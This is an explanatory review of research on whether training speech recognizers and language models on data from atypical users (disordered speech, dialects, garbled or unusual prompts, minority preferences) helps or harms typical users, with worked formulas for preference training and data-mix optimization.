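# Does Feedback from Atypical Users Improve Intent Inference for All Users?

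## What does it mean for atypical feedback to help everyone?

Intent inference means working out what a person wants from what they say, do or choose. Speech recognizers and chatbots learn to do this mostly from data such as recordings with transcripts, examples of good answers, and judgments about which of two answers is better. Most of that data comes from typical users making ordinary requests. An atypical user is someone whose preferences or way of expressing a request are uncommon in the training data. Collecting more data from such users, or giving more weight to the data they have already provided, might improve a system for everyone. It might also help only the people who supplied the data, or make the system worse for the average user.

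Most people who want to know what three times nine minus seven is would type something like "3 x 9 - 7 = ?", but one prompt in a public collection of preference data reads "!! Three x 9 minus s3v3n EQ-uals ??". Whoever wrote it presumably wanted the same answer, 20. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) lists this prompt among those on which annotators disagreed. They had to choose between a response that refused to evaluate the expression and one that tried to interpret it. Unusual phrasing can also have a physical cause. People with the motor disease ALS who type by moving their eyes have good reason to drop words. They usually manage fewer than ten words a minute, compared with up to 190 for English speech, according to *Using large language models to accelerate communication for eye gaze typing users*.

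The same collection contains an ordinarily worded question, "Is a gold or silver necklace better for a gift?" One reply gave 356 words of factors to consider, the other explained in 53 words that it depends on the person, and the annotators disagreed about which was better. A system that understands the arithmetic prompt can satisfy both users with the same reply, but even a perfect understanding of the necklace question doesn't help in the same way unless the system also knows who is asking.

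### Hard, rare, in the minority, or just noise

People use "atypical" for at least four things. A *hard example* is one that a given model gets wrong or learns late. Hardness depends on the model. At least one of the chatbots whose replies the annotators compared failed on the "s3v3n" line, but a strong model of 2026 would very likely answer it at once. A *rare example* is of a kind that seldom occurs in the data, whether or not it is hard for the model. A *minority preference* is a stable preference held by a smaller group that conflicts with the larger group's, such as a preference for 53-word answers in a population that mostly prefers long ones. *Label noise* is a label that does not reflect what the annotator wants, because they clicked the wrong button or never read the replies.

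Hard examples and noisy ones are easy to confuse because developers often look for problem examples by their loss, which measures how badly the model did on each one, and both kinds have high loss. *Differences Between Hard and Noisy-labeled Samples* (2023) points out that using such measures to filter out noisy labels can also remove hard examples with correct labels, which carry useful information.

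In *Dissecting Sample Hardness*, Seedat, Imrie and van der Schaar (2024) use probabilities to distinguish mislabeled examples from rare but valid ones. Mislabeling changes P(*y* | *x*), the probability of label *y* given input *x*, but not the distribution of inputs. A rare but valid example has a correct label and an input with a small, nonzero probability. Seedat et al. argue that developers shouldn't automatically discard such examples and may need to collect more of them. Applied to preference data, however, this definition groups minority preferences with mistakes. The person who likes short necklace answers sees the same *x* as everyone else but gives a different *y*, and so does someone who selects the wrong answer by accident.

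We can tell those two people apart by how they behave on other occasions. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) count stability over time and under rewording among the signs of a genuine preference. They also describe a case that consistency checks miss, in which one annotator takes "helpful" to mean informative, another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, and each applies their own reading consistently.

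Zhang and colleagues give some idea of the proportions. Preferences diverged on 39% of the pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other. Differences over length played a part in 38% and 44% of the disagreements they classified, while disputes over refusals on grounds of capability, the "s3v3n" kind, figured in only 4% of each. In ordinary chat data, then, people who want different things are a much commoner source of disagreement than people who phrase things oddly. (These are disagreements among annotators, who are usually not the people who typed the request.)

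### How a model learns what people want

A language model is first trained to predict text. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to the training that follows, gives the usual order as demonstrations, then preferences, then reinforcement learning. Demonstrations are requests paired with good answers, and training the model to imitate those answers is called supervised fine-tuning.

OpenAI's InstructGPT is the classic example of the first two steps. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and used some 13,000 prompts for demonstrations. The contractors then ranked the model's outputs on about 33,000 prompts, and they agreed with one another about 73% of the time. To save money, most comparisons were labeled by only one contractor each, so for most of them we can't tell whether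 a second person would have chosen differently.

Such rankings break down into preference pairs: a prompt with two responses, one marked as preferred. To learn from them, developers need an assumption about how preferences produce choices, and the common one is the Bradley-Terry model:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

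Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the responses, $r(x,y)$ is a score for a response, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If the scores are equal, each response has a 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance, and a two-point lead gives it 88%. The formula has no variable for the person choosing, so the same $r$ applies to everyone.

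A reward model is a network trained to compute $r$. Training minimizes the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, where $y_w$ is the preferred response and $y_l$ is the rejected one. This makes the recorded choices as probable as possible under the model. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to produce high-scoring responses while keeping it close to the model it started from.

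Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that developers can skip the separate reward model. Their method, DPO, trains the language model directly on the pairs. Its loss compares an implied reward, $s$, for the two responses in each pair:

$$s(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{pairs}} \log \sigma\big(s(x,y_w) - s(x,y_l)\big)$$

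- $N$ is the number of preference pairs, so the loss is an average over all of them.
- $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives response $y$ to prompt $x$.
- $\pi_0(y \mid x)$ is the same probability under a frozen reference model, normally the model as it was before preference training.
- $\beta$ is a positive number that sets how strongly training holds the model near the reference.

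The implied reward for a response is positive when the model is more likely than the reference model to give it. If training starts from the reference model, both responses in each pair start with a reward of zero, so every pair has a loss of log 2, or about 0.69.

Rafailov and colleagues also derive how much weight each pair gets in the parameter update. The weight scales with $\sigma$ applied to the rejected response's implied reward minus the preferred one's. A pair that the model already orders correctly by two points gets a factor of 0.12, while a pair that it orders wrongly by two points gets 0.88, about seven times as much. So DPO by default gives more weight to examples the model gets wrong, whether the cause is odd phrasing, an unusual taste or a misclick.

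Human judgments now enter some of these pipelines only indirectly. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) breaks down the DPO data for the open model Olmo 3 into 125,000 pairs from a heuristic, 125,000 with a GPT model as judge, and 10,000 multi-turn pairs. The model's report, *Olmo 3* (2025), treats DPO as a way to improve capability as well as match human taste. *Rufus-Air* (2026) describes a recipe that uses reinforcement learning against a ready-made reward model and takes only the prompts from human preference data. Where a program can check the result, as with a math answer or a software test, the reward uses no human preferences. An atypical user's prompts can still enter these pipelines directly, but that user's judgments count only if somebody collected them for the judge or the reward model.

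### Average error and the typical user

All of these losses are averages over examples. Ordinary training makes the average as small as it can, a procedure known as empirical risk minimization, and a kind of example that makes up 1% of the data will usually have a small say in the result. (Developers can change this by multiplying some examples' losses by a fixed factor, which is importance weighting, or by minimizing the largest group loss, which is group distributionally robust optimization.)

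Evaluation usually averages as well. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, write the error over a whole population as

$$R = \sum_g \gamma_g R_g$$

where $R_g$ is the error on group $g$ and $\gamma_g$ is that group's share of the population. The share among users can be quite different from the share in the training data.

Take an invented population in which 90% of users are typical and 10% atypical. The system fails typical users 10% of the time and atypical users 40% of the time, so the average error is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 40 = 13%. Now a developer trains on data from atypical users, and their error falls to 25%. The effect on typical users is the *spillover*, and it could go several ways:

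| | Typical users' error | Atypical users' error | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 10% | 40% | 13.0% |
| Positive spillover | 9% | 25% | 10.6% |
| Zero spillover | 10% | 25% | 11.5% |
| Small negative spillover | 11% | 25% | 12.4% |
| Larger negative spillover | 12% | 25% | 13.3% |

With a small negative spillover, the average still improves even though nine in ten users belong to a group that now gets worse service. At these shares, the average improves whenever atypical users gain more than nine points for each point that typical users lose, so a better average is weak evidence that everyone gained. The result for typical users is also an average, so some of them may lose and others gain even when spillover is zero. For requests like the necklace one, error has to be measured against each user's own preference, because there is no shared right answer.

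Rolf and colleagues found something similar in real data when they varied the mix of two groups in five datasets while keeping the training set the same size. Over the middle range of mixes, the population's loss barely changed, while the separate groups' losses could change considerably. Teleki, Wenzel and colleagues (2026), in *A Cross-Community Agenda for Speech AI*, object to a popular speech recognition leaderboard that ranks systems by one average word error rate over dozens of unrelated benchmarks and conditions.

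### Adding data and replacing data

A developer with 10,000 preference pairs from typical users could add 1,000 pairs from atypical users, or replace 1,000 of the typical pairs with atypical ones and keep the total at 10,000. Because annotation budgets are limited, replacement is often the realistic option.

Rolf and colleagues propose an approximate formula for a group's error that makes the difference clear. In simplified notation,

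$$R_g \approx a_g\, n_g^{-p} + b_g\, n^{-q} + c_g$$

where $n_g$ is the number of training examples from group $g$, $n$ is the total number of examples, $c_g$ is error that more data won't remove, $p$ and $q$ are positive, and the other constants are zero or more. The $a$ term shrinks only with the group's own data, and the $b$ term shrinks with anybody's. One of their illustrations is a linear prediction in which two groups share the same slopes but have different intercepts. Data from either group sharpen the estimate of the slopes, but only a group's own data can pin down its intercept.

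Under this formula, adding atypical data raises $n$ without changing $n_g$, so the error for typical users falls or stays the same. Replacing typical data with atypical data lowers $n_g$ without changing $n$, so their error rises or stays the same.

The formula more or less assumes this result, because in it an example from one group is worth zero or more to every other group, and there is no term for examples that contradict each other. Rolf and colleagues acknowledge that the real relationship can be more complicated, since some groups resemble each other more than others do.

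If typical users do better after the developer adds 1,000 atypical pairs, they might have done better still with 1,000 more typical ones. Researchers need to compare the two to show that atypical data are *especially* good for everybody, but not to show only that atypical data do no harm.

### Why some expect a benefit and others a cost

The hope that atypical feedback will help everyone has a famous precedent in accessible design. Stanford Social Innovation Review's *The Curb Cut Effect* describes how disabled activists pressed Berkeley, California, into installing its first official curb ramp in 1972. Parents with strollers, workers with carts and travelers with luggage began using the ramps that followed, and a study at a Florida shopping mall found that nine in ten pedestrians with nothing to push or carry went out of their way to use one. The essay is advocacy against the suspicion that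 helping one group must hurt another, and it collects successes without counting failures. Teleki and colleagues suggest that designing speech AI around people who rely on communication devices may similarly benefit others, but they doubt that the lessons will carry over cleanly to every underserved speaker.

Applied to training, the argument is roughly that a model that has to handle "s3v3n" and clipped eye-typed requests can't rely as much on familiar wording and has to work out what the user means. This would help typical users, who also mistype, hurry and leave words out.

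Hamid, Moussaoui and colleagues (2024), in *Inclusive Design of AI's Explanations*, tested the curb-cut idea on an interface. An AI team had redesigned its explanations of a game-playing agent to suit neglected problem-solving styles. The 35 people who used the new version understood the agent better than the 34 who used the old one, but they seem to have become worse at predicting its next move, which the researchers call a "curb-fence" effect. Because the experiment changed an interface rather than a training set, it isn't evidence about spillover in models, but it does show that whether a change helps everyone can depend on the measure used.

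People who expect feedback from atypical users to make a model worse for other users can point out that all users share the model's parameters, whereas a ramp takes little from those who could manage the step. Suppose the two groups with different intercepts had to share one. The fitted line would run somewhere between them, and moving it closer to the small group would move it further from the large one. Large language models have far more capacity than a straight line, so we would need to measure how often they run into this limit.

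Conflicting labels are a separate problem, which extra capacity won't solve if the model cannot distinguish between users. Unlike the people at the curb, who all wanted to cross the street, the people asking about necklaces want different replies. Ouyang and colleagues accept that no one can train a system aligned to everyone's preferences at once. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, argue that training on average feedback tends to favor the majority. They acknowledge that their remedy, optimizing for the worst-served group, may lower average performance.

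## Does training on unusual speech and writing hurt typical users?

Speech recognition is the cleanest test of cases where users share an intent and differ only in how they express it. If two people both say "turn on the kitchen lights" and one of them slurs the words because of Parkinson's disease, the correct transcript is the same for both, so their labels don't conflict as they would with the necklaces. Training on slurred speech could still hurt typical users by using up some of the model's limited capacity and training time.

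### A thousand hours of disordered speech

Tobin, Tomanek and Venugopalan (2024), in *Towards a Single ASR Model That Generalizes to Disordered Speech*, tested this at Google on a speech recognizer with 2 billion parameters. They mixed about 1,158 hours of recordings from 1,246 speakers into the roughly 100,000 hours of transcribed speech that the recognizer normally trains on. The added recordings came from Project Euphonia, Google's collection of speech affected by conditions such as ALS, cerebral palsy and Down syndrome, and had no labels to distinguish them from the rest.

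The main test set had 199 speakers who were not in the training data, reading phrases that were not in it either. This separation meant discarding about 18% of the collection, but it stops a model from scoring well by memorizing speakers or phrases.

The researchers then varied the sampling weight, which sets how often training draws on the disordered speech. The table gives word error rates, which count wrong, missing and extra words as a percentage of the words in the correct transcript. The first three columns of results cover speakers with mild, moderate and severe disorders. The last three cover typical speech, including the clean and the more difficult ("Other") recordings in LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook readings.

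| Weight | Mild | Moderate | Severe | US English | LibriSpeech-Clean | LibriSpeech-Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.7 | 29.5 | 48.1 | 13.5 | 2.4 | 4.6 |
| 0.001 | 9.7 | 26.5 | 44.5 | 13.5 | 2.4 | 4.5 |
| 0.01 | 8.2 | 21.9 | 35.2 | 13.5 | 2.4 | 4.5 |
| 0.1 | 7.3 | 19.6 | 31.3 | 13.5 | 2.4 | 4.6 |
| 1 | 10.3 | 23.1 | 33.8 | 13.5 | 2.4 | 4.6 |
| 10 | 15.1 | 29.8 | 42.6 | 13.6 | 2.6 | 4.8 |

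At the best weight, 0.1, errors on disordered speech fell by 33% overall and by about a third at every severity level. They also fell by 26% on spontaneous conversation from 29 people with speech disorders, even though the added training data contained only prompted phrases. Accuracy for typical speakers did not measurably decline at this weight, and the average error rate across 18 other languages stayed at 19.4%.

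Typical speakers hardly gained anything either. The only sign of a benefit to them is the drop from 4.6% to 4.5% on LibriSpeech-Other at the two lowest weights, the smallest change visible at the table's level of rounding. Tobin and colleagues suggest that the disordered speech helped with noisier recordings. They may be right, but a tenth of a point is weak evidence for a curb-cut effect. The experiment does show a large gain for atypical speakers with almost no loss of accuracy for anyone else.

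The researchers probably changed the training mixture more than the weights suggest. They rescaled all the weights to sum to one. If the original weights already did, a weight of 0.1 means that about 9% of training draws came from disordered speech, a weight of 1 means half, and a weight of 10 means 91%. Every run had the same number of training steps, so each extra draw of disordered speech replaced a draw of something else. Under that assumption, accuracy for typical users held steady even when they supplied only half the draws.

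At a weight of 10, error rates for typical speakers did rise, by 0.1 to 0.2 points. The overweighting was meant to help people with disordered speech, but it did the most harm to those with mild disorders. Their error rate rose from 10.7% to 15.1%, which was worse than if Google had added no disordered speech at all. People with severe disorders still had a lower error rate than they started with (42.6% against 48.1%), but it was well above the 31.3% they had at the best weight.

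One possible reason is that the model began to memorize the training phrases. *Fine-Tuning a Transducer for Impaired Speech* (Nguyen, Dinh and Phan, 2026) provides some evidence that this happens. It reports on a public recognizer trained on about 950 hours of impaired speech from the Speech Accessibility Project. For new speakers, the recognizer got 2.58% of characters wrong on sentences that had occurred in training and 6.42% on new sentences. The original recognizer had done worse on the sentences from training than on the new ones, so they weren't simply easier.

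### When typical speech drops out of the mix

Google kept typical speech in the training data throughout, which seems to matter a good deal. In *Speech Recognition with LLMs Adapted to Disordered Speech Using Reinforcement Learning*, Nagpal, Venugopalan and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model, Gemma 2B, to transcribe audio. When trained on LibriSpeech alone, it had a word error rate of 17.1% on typical speech and 70.9% on disordered speech. When trained on 30% disordered and 70% typical speech, its error rates were 17.2% and 50.4%. The larger recognizer showed the same pattern.

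The researchers then continued with reinforcement learning on disordered speech only, rewarding transcripts for having few word errors and, in most runs, for preserving the speaker's meaning. The error rate on disordered speech fell further, to between 41.0% and 42.6%, but on typical speech it rose to between 20.2% and 23.9%. The share of typical-speech transcripts that a second model judged to preserve the meaning fell from 85.6% to between 72% and 76%. Results on typical speech worsened even though the training included a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. Ordinary fine-tuning on disordered speech alone worsened results for both groups.

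This is a weak recognizer by current standards (the larger Google model has a word error rate of 2.4% on clean audiobooks), and a stronger one might lose less accuracy on typical speech. The researchers also didn't try the obvious remedy of including typical speech in the reinforcement learning stage. Still, the result fits with *AS-ASR* (2025), which describes tuning a very small recognizer on talks by fluent speakers and recordings of people with aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. That model kept its accuracy on fluent speech, with a word error rate of 11.6%.

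Research on impaired speech often leaves typical speakers out of the testing as well. *The Interspeech 2025 Speech Accessibility Project Challenge* (2025) describes a contest in which 22 teams used more than 400 hours of speech, all of it impaired. Nguyen and colleagues entered the follow-up contest and also trained and tested only on the project's speakers. For new speakers saying new sentences, their training cut character errors by 41% among the people whose speech an off-the-shelf recognizer transcribed least accurately and by 20% among those whose speech it transcribed most accurately. The second group is the closest to typical users in the data. Its error rate fell from 2.38% to 1.91%, but the uncertainty intervals overlap, so we can say only that there is no sign of harm.

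A much smaller experiment did find harm to such a speaker. Raja, Ganesan and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncratic Versus Normative Modeling of Atypical Speech Recognition*, worked with eight people who have dysarthria, a disorder of the muscles used in speech. They tested each person's speech on a recognizer trained on others in the group. The average word error rate fell from 70.94% to 49.30%, but for the man with the mildest dysarthria it rose from 7.08% to 9.77%. Each recognizer was trained on only six people and no typical speech, so it probably learned those six voices more than it learned to handle varied speech. One man's result also can't settle whether training on atypical speech hurts typical users.

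### Shared models and personal ones

Giving atypical speakers their own models, instead of training a shared one on their speech, leaves typical users unaffected. It also works better for the atypical speakers. Tobin and colleagues compared their shared recognizer with personalized ones, each tuned to a single speaker, on a subset of 1,134 test recordings. Training on disordered speech cut the shared recognizer's error rate from 28.8% to 17.5%, which closed 64% of the gap to the personalized models' 11.3%. The personalized models were far smaller, at about 140 million parameters, so a personalized version of the large recognizer might do better still.

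Personalization requires recordings from each user, which can be exhausting to make for someone whose condition affects stamina or literacy. Other people's data can reduce that burden. Raja and colleagues also tuned a recognizer to each person individually, and the error rate averaged 36.54%. Training on the other speakers first and then on the individual gave 36.53%, so the extra stage didn't help on average. They emphasize a figure of 32.58%, which they got by picking the best of several combined models for each person. They apparently picked by test score, so the figure is optimistic. The more useful result in practice is that the combined approach reached 36.43% with only 128 recordings per person, whereas individual tuning reached 36.99% with 256.

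Xiao, Peng and Zhang (2025), in *Cross-Learning Fine-Tuning Strategy for Dysarthric Speech Recognition Via CDSD database*, report a clearer benefit in Mandarin. Fine-tuning on several dysarthric speakers at once gave word error rates up to 13.15% lower than fine-tuning on one. They had expected the speakers' different patterns to interfere with one another.

Word error rates measure intent inference only indirectly, since a recognizer can miss a "the" and still turn on the right lights. Tomanek, Beaufays and colleagues (2021) measured intent directly in *On-Device Personalization of Automatic Speech Recognition Models for Disordered Speech*. They fed transcripts of home-automation commands to Google Assistant and checked whether it derived the same intent as from a perfect transcript. The median success rate among 20 speakers with disordered speech was 40% with a recognizer trained on typical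 speech, 71% after training on *other* people with speech disorders, and 81% after the speaker had also recorded 50 short phrases. Most of the improvement therefore came from training on other people's speech.

### Dialects, second languages and typing errors

Language models also serve people with unusual phrasing less well. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) gave 34 open-weight models English prompts that varied in fluency, and the least fluent prompts got substantially worse answers than the most fluent. The models mirrored the user's vocabulary and rhetorical style but didn't copy misspellings. *Individual and Combined Effects of English as a Second Language and Typos* (2026) found that second-language phrasing and typos together generally lower performance more than either does alone.

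Those are tests of finished models. Far fewer experiments train on such writing and then also test standard users. *DialectLLM* (2026), for instance, reports that training on about 365,000 dialect examples raised accuracy on the first turn of its dialogues from 30% to around 90%. But the test was a dialect benchmark built by the same method as the training data, so it doesn't show how the training affected standard users.

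*Evaluating Japanese Dialect Robustness Across Speech and Text-based Large Language Models* (2026) does report results for standard speakers. Adding dialect recordings to the training data generally made models better at handling dialect. Scores for standard Japanese again barely changed, moving by no more than about 0.02 in either direction and rising slightly on average.

The clearest case of harm involves image generators. Zhou, An and colleagues (2025), in *DialectGen*, collected pairs of prompts that differed in one word, such as "brand new sneakers" and "brand new kicks". They tried several ways of teaching the generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 to treat both alike. An automatic measure scored how well each image matched the standard-English description, with higher being better:

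| Training | Ordinary standard prompts | Standard prompts using words with a second, dialect meaning | Dialect prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.5 | 72.8 | 57.8 |
| Fine-tuning the image decoder | 65.0 | 52.1 | 60.9 |
| DPO, adapted to images | 63.9 | 50.3 | 63.5 |
| Tuning the text encoder on dialect | 67.1 | 46.3 | 78.0 |
| The same, with two safeguards | 74.8 | 71.2 | 77.7 |

The middle column has the worst losses. "Whip" can mean a car in African American English, and a model that learns this too crudely will presumably draw cars for people who wanted a whip. Here the assumption that only expression differs starts to break down, because the same word now has two correct readings, and the model has to use the rest of the sentence to choose between them. (The dialect prompts did supply enough context. Native speakers had checked that each was unambiguous.)

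One safeguard penalized the text encoder, the part of the system that reads the prompt, for changing how it treated ordinary captions. The other made it keep its old reading of double-meaning words in standard sentences. Together they recovered nearly all of the losses, leaving performance for standard users slightly below where it began, and lowered the dialect score by only 0.3 points. So the damage came mostly from training on dialect without preserving standard meanings, much as reinforcement learning on disordered speech alone damaged performance on typical speech.

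### Garbled instructions

Alajrami, Tan and Aletras (2025), in *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions*, come closest to testing whether practice with wording like "s3v3n" helps everyone. They fine-tuned four language models on about 123,000 instructions with answers, garbling 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the instructions by deleting, shuffling, replacing, inserting or misspelling words. The garbled instructions replaced clean ones rather than being added to them, which is the harsher test for typical users.

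Training on garbled instructions had almost no effect on accuracy with clean prompts, which are the ones that matter for spillover to typical users. When the share of garbled instructions in training rose from none to all, Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy changed from 78.1% to 78.6% on a test of general knowledge, from 81.8% to 81.7% on difficult reasoning tasks, and from 82.3% to 82.0% on school math. The smaller Llama model had one striking gain, from 63.0% to 66.2% on the reasoning tasks. But its scores at the intermediate levels of garbling were 66.0%, 62.7% and 62.9%, and this uneven pattern looks more like chance variation in training than a benefit of garbling.

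Alajrami and colleagues are more optimistic, and they explain the gains much as proponents of the curb-cut argument do. But their follow-up casts doubt on this explanation. When they shuffled *every* word of the instructions, the smaller Llama model still did about as well as with clean ones, or better. They acknowledge that the model may have inferred the task largely from the accompanying text, which they left intact. If a paragraph and its shorter rewrite are enough to show that the task is summarizing, the model can ignore the instruction and doesn't learn to infer intent from it.

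The gains on garbled prompts were small too. With every test prompt garbled, the 70B Llama model rose from 71.4% to 72.8% on general knowledge and from 70.1% to 70.8% on reasoning, far smaller gains than the one-third reduction in errors for disordered speech. Large language models' training data already includes a great deal of bad spelling, whereas Google's recognizer had no disordered speech in its earlier training data. It is also unclear how well random deletions imitate real people's writing, since someone typing with their eyes drops the words that matter least.

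### Reward models and rephrased requests

If a reward model ranks responses differently when a user rewords a request, the language model trained with it will learn to respond to the wording. In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) measured how often this happens, using a benchmark of 1,097 cases, each with four responses in different styles. For each response, they generated a prompt that it suits best and two paraphrases of that prompt. A reward model counts as consistent if it ranks the four responses in the same order for all three phrasings.

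The reward model with the highest accuracy in choosing between two responses, at 69.97%, gave the same ranking for all three phrasings of a prompt in only 57.95% of cases. General-purpose language models asked to write out a full ranking were far less consistent, at between 1.6% and 16%. One of them, Qwen3-235B, was almost as accurate as the best reward model, at 69.77%, but was consistent in only 16.34% of cases. The measure is strict, because swapping third and fourth place counts as a failure. Language models wrote all the prompts, so real users' rewordings might have a larger or smaller effect.

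The paraphrases in *RMGAP* are fluent, so typical users also stand to gain from a reward model that is less sensitive to phrasing.

Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, tried to train one. They had a language model paraphrase the responses in the training data (paraphrasing prompts had worked less well in early trials) and added a penalty for scoring the two versions differently. For each example, training minimized

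$$\big(r(x,y) - h\big)^2 + \alpha\,\big(r(x,y) - r(x,\tilde{y})\big)^2$$

where $h$ is the rating in the data, $\tilde{y}$ is the paraphrase of response $y$, and $\alpha$, normally 10, sets the strength of the penalty. They tested the result on a standard benchmark and on altered versions of it, with changes that ranged from paraphrases and typing errors to stray quotation marks. The table shows how often the model preferred the right response, before and after adding the penalty:

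| Type of request | Original wording | Altered wording |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% → 90.5% | 78.3% → 82.6% |
| Difficult chat | 70.6% → 66.4% | 54.1% → 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% → 78.9% | 75.3% → 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% → 84.9% | 65.9% → 69.1% |

Accuracy on the original wording fell in all four categories, but this drop may overstate the cost to typical users. Wu and colleagues argue that the original benchmark inflates the scores of models that have overfitted to its quirks. In its math problems, for example, correct and incorrect answers consistently use different formatting, so a model can score well without checking the math.

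The researchers also used the reward models as they are normally used, to select and train a language model's responses to unaltered prompts. Responses chosen with the more robust reward model won more often than those chosen with the standard one, in up to 59% of comparisons. This is the best evidence here that training for unusual wording can improve results for typical users. It would be more convincing with human judges, because the language model that picked the winners, Llama 3 70B, had also written the paraphrases used in training.

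## How much of the training data should come from small groups?

Google's researchers found the best weight for disordered speech by trying several. Developers who can choose what data to collect would like to know the best share in advance. Rolf and colleagues calculate it from their formula for a group's error, which in full notation is

$$R_g \approx \sigma_g^2\, n_g^{-p} + \tau_g^2\, n^{-q} + \delta_g$$

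As before, the first term shrinks only as the group's own data ($n_g$) grows, the second shrinks as the total ($n$) grows, and the third doesn't shrink with more data. The first term starts high (large $\sigma_g$) for a group whose speech or writing follows patterns that can't be learned from other people's data. The exponent $p$ sets how fast this term shrinks. Doubling the group's data halves it if $p = 1$ but cuts it by only 13% if $p = 0.2$. Atypical users' data can help typical users only by shrinking the second term, which all groups share.

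### The mix with the lowest average error

Suppose the developer can afford $n$ examples and takes a share $\alpha_g$ of them from group $g$, so that $n_g = \alpha_g n$. The average error counts each group by its share of the population, $\gamma_g$. Changing the mix doesn't change $n$, so the second and third terms stay the same, and the developer only has to minimize

$$\sum_g \gamma_g\,\sigma_g^2\,\alpha_g^{-p}$$

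At the best mix, swapping an example from one group for an example from another can't lower the average any further. The next example must therefore be worth the same whichever group it comes from, which means that $\gamma_g\,\sigma_g^2\,\alpha_g^{-(p+1)}$ has the same value for every group. Solving for $\alpha_g$ gives

$$\alpha_g = \frac{(\gamma_g \sigma_g^2)^{1/(p+1)}}{\sum_h (\gamma_h \sigma_h^2)^{1/(p+1)}}$$

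where the sum in the denominator runs over all the groups.

Take a population with 10% atypical and 90% typical users, and let $p = 1$, with the same $\sigma$ for both groups and no second or third term. The best shares are then proportional to $\sqrt{0.1}$ and $\sqrt{0.9}$, a ratio of 1 to 3, so atypical users should supply 25% of the data. Here is what that does with 10,000 preference pairs, if $\sigma$ is such that atypical users start with an error of 20%:

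| Mix | Atypical pairs | Atypical users' error | Typical users' error | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the population | 1,000 | 20.0% | 2.2% | 4.0% |
| Lowest average error | 2,500 | 8.0% | 2.7% | 3.2% |

The average error falls by 20% and atypical users' error by 60%, but typical users' error rises by 20%. Even a developer who cares only about the average, not fairness, would overrepresent the small group, and nine in ten users would get slightly worse service.

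The reason is diminishing returns. With 1,000 atypical pairs and 9,000 typical ones, the next atypical pair lowers atypical users' error 81 times as much as the next typical pair lowers typical users' error. Atypical users have a ninth as much weight in the average error as typical users, so the next atypical pair lowers that average nine times as much as the next typical pair.

How far the developer should go depends heavily on $p$. If we keep everything else in the example the same, smaller exponents give the following changes relative to a mix that matches the population:

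| $p$ | Best atypical share | Atypical users' error | Typical users' error | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | −60% | +20% | −20% |
| 0.5 | 19% | −27% | +5% | −2.8% |
| 0.2 | 14% | −6% | +0.9% | −0.2% |

At $p = 0.2$ there is hardly any average improvement left to gain from choosing the mix well.

The groups may also differ in $\sigma$. If $\sigma^2$ were four times as large for atypical users, their best share at $p = 1$ would rise from 25% to 40%. If it were less than a ninth as large, they should supply less than their 10% population share, because they would need few examples. With more than two groups, a mid-sized group's best share can also exceed its population share. Rolf and colleagues give an example with population shares of 68%, 30%, 1% and 1%. With equal $\sigma$ and $p = 1$, the 30% group should supply about 35% of the data and each of the smallest groups about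 6%, while the largest should supply less than its 68%.

### Adding atypical data instead

Typical users lose in these examples because each extra atypical pair replaces a typical one. To see what happens when the developer adds pairs, we can give both groups a shared term that comes to two percentage points at 10,000 pairs and shrinks in proportion to the total (so $q = 1$):

| Training data | Atypical users' error | Typical users' error | Average error |
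|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 atypical, 9,000 typical | 22.0% | 4.2% | 6.0% |
| Replace: 2,500 atypical, 7,500 typical | 10.0% | 4.7% | 5.2% |
| Add: 3,000 atypical, 9,000 typical | 8.3% | 3.9% | 4.3% |
| Add: 1,000 atypical, 11,000 typical | 21.7% | 3.5% | 5.3% |

Adding 2,000 atypical pairs helps everyone, but typical users would have gained about twice as much from 2,000 more typical pairs, which shrink both terms in the formula for typical users. In this formula, a group's own data always help it at least as much as the same amount of data from another group, so the argument for atypical data has to be that they improve the average or help atypical users themselves.

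Replacement did not measurably hurt results for Google's typical speakers, perhaps because Google had so much ordinary speech that their own-data term was already close to zero. That term is probably not so small for a developer with a few thousand preference pairs.

### What happened on five datasets

Rolf and colleagues fitted the formula to five datasets, letting the exponents differ between groups:

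| Dataset | What the model predicts | Groups | Own-data exponent $p$ | Shared term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-4 (photos) | Air or land travel | Animals / vehicles | 0.47 / 0.54 | Near zero for both |
| ISIC (skin lesions) | Malignant or benign | Patients 55 and over / under 55 | 0.20 / 0.13 | Near zero / substantial |
| Goodreads (book reviews) | Star rating | History / fantasy | 0.07 / 0.02 | Larger than own-data term |
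| Mooc (online courses) | Whether a student earns a certificate | Secondary education or less / more | 0.14 / 0.07 | Larger than own-data term |
| Adult (census records) | Income above $50,000 | Women / men | 0.02 / 0.21 | Larger than own-data term |

How much a group can benefit from other groups' data therefore varies widely. Photos of vehicles had almost no effect on the model's accuracy on animals. But for fantasy reviews, doubling the fantasy data would shrink the own-data term by about 1%, while doubling the whole dataset would shrink the shared term by about 24%.

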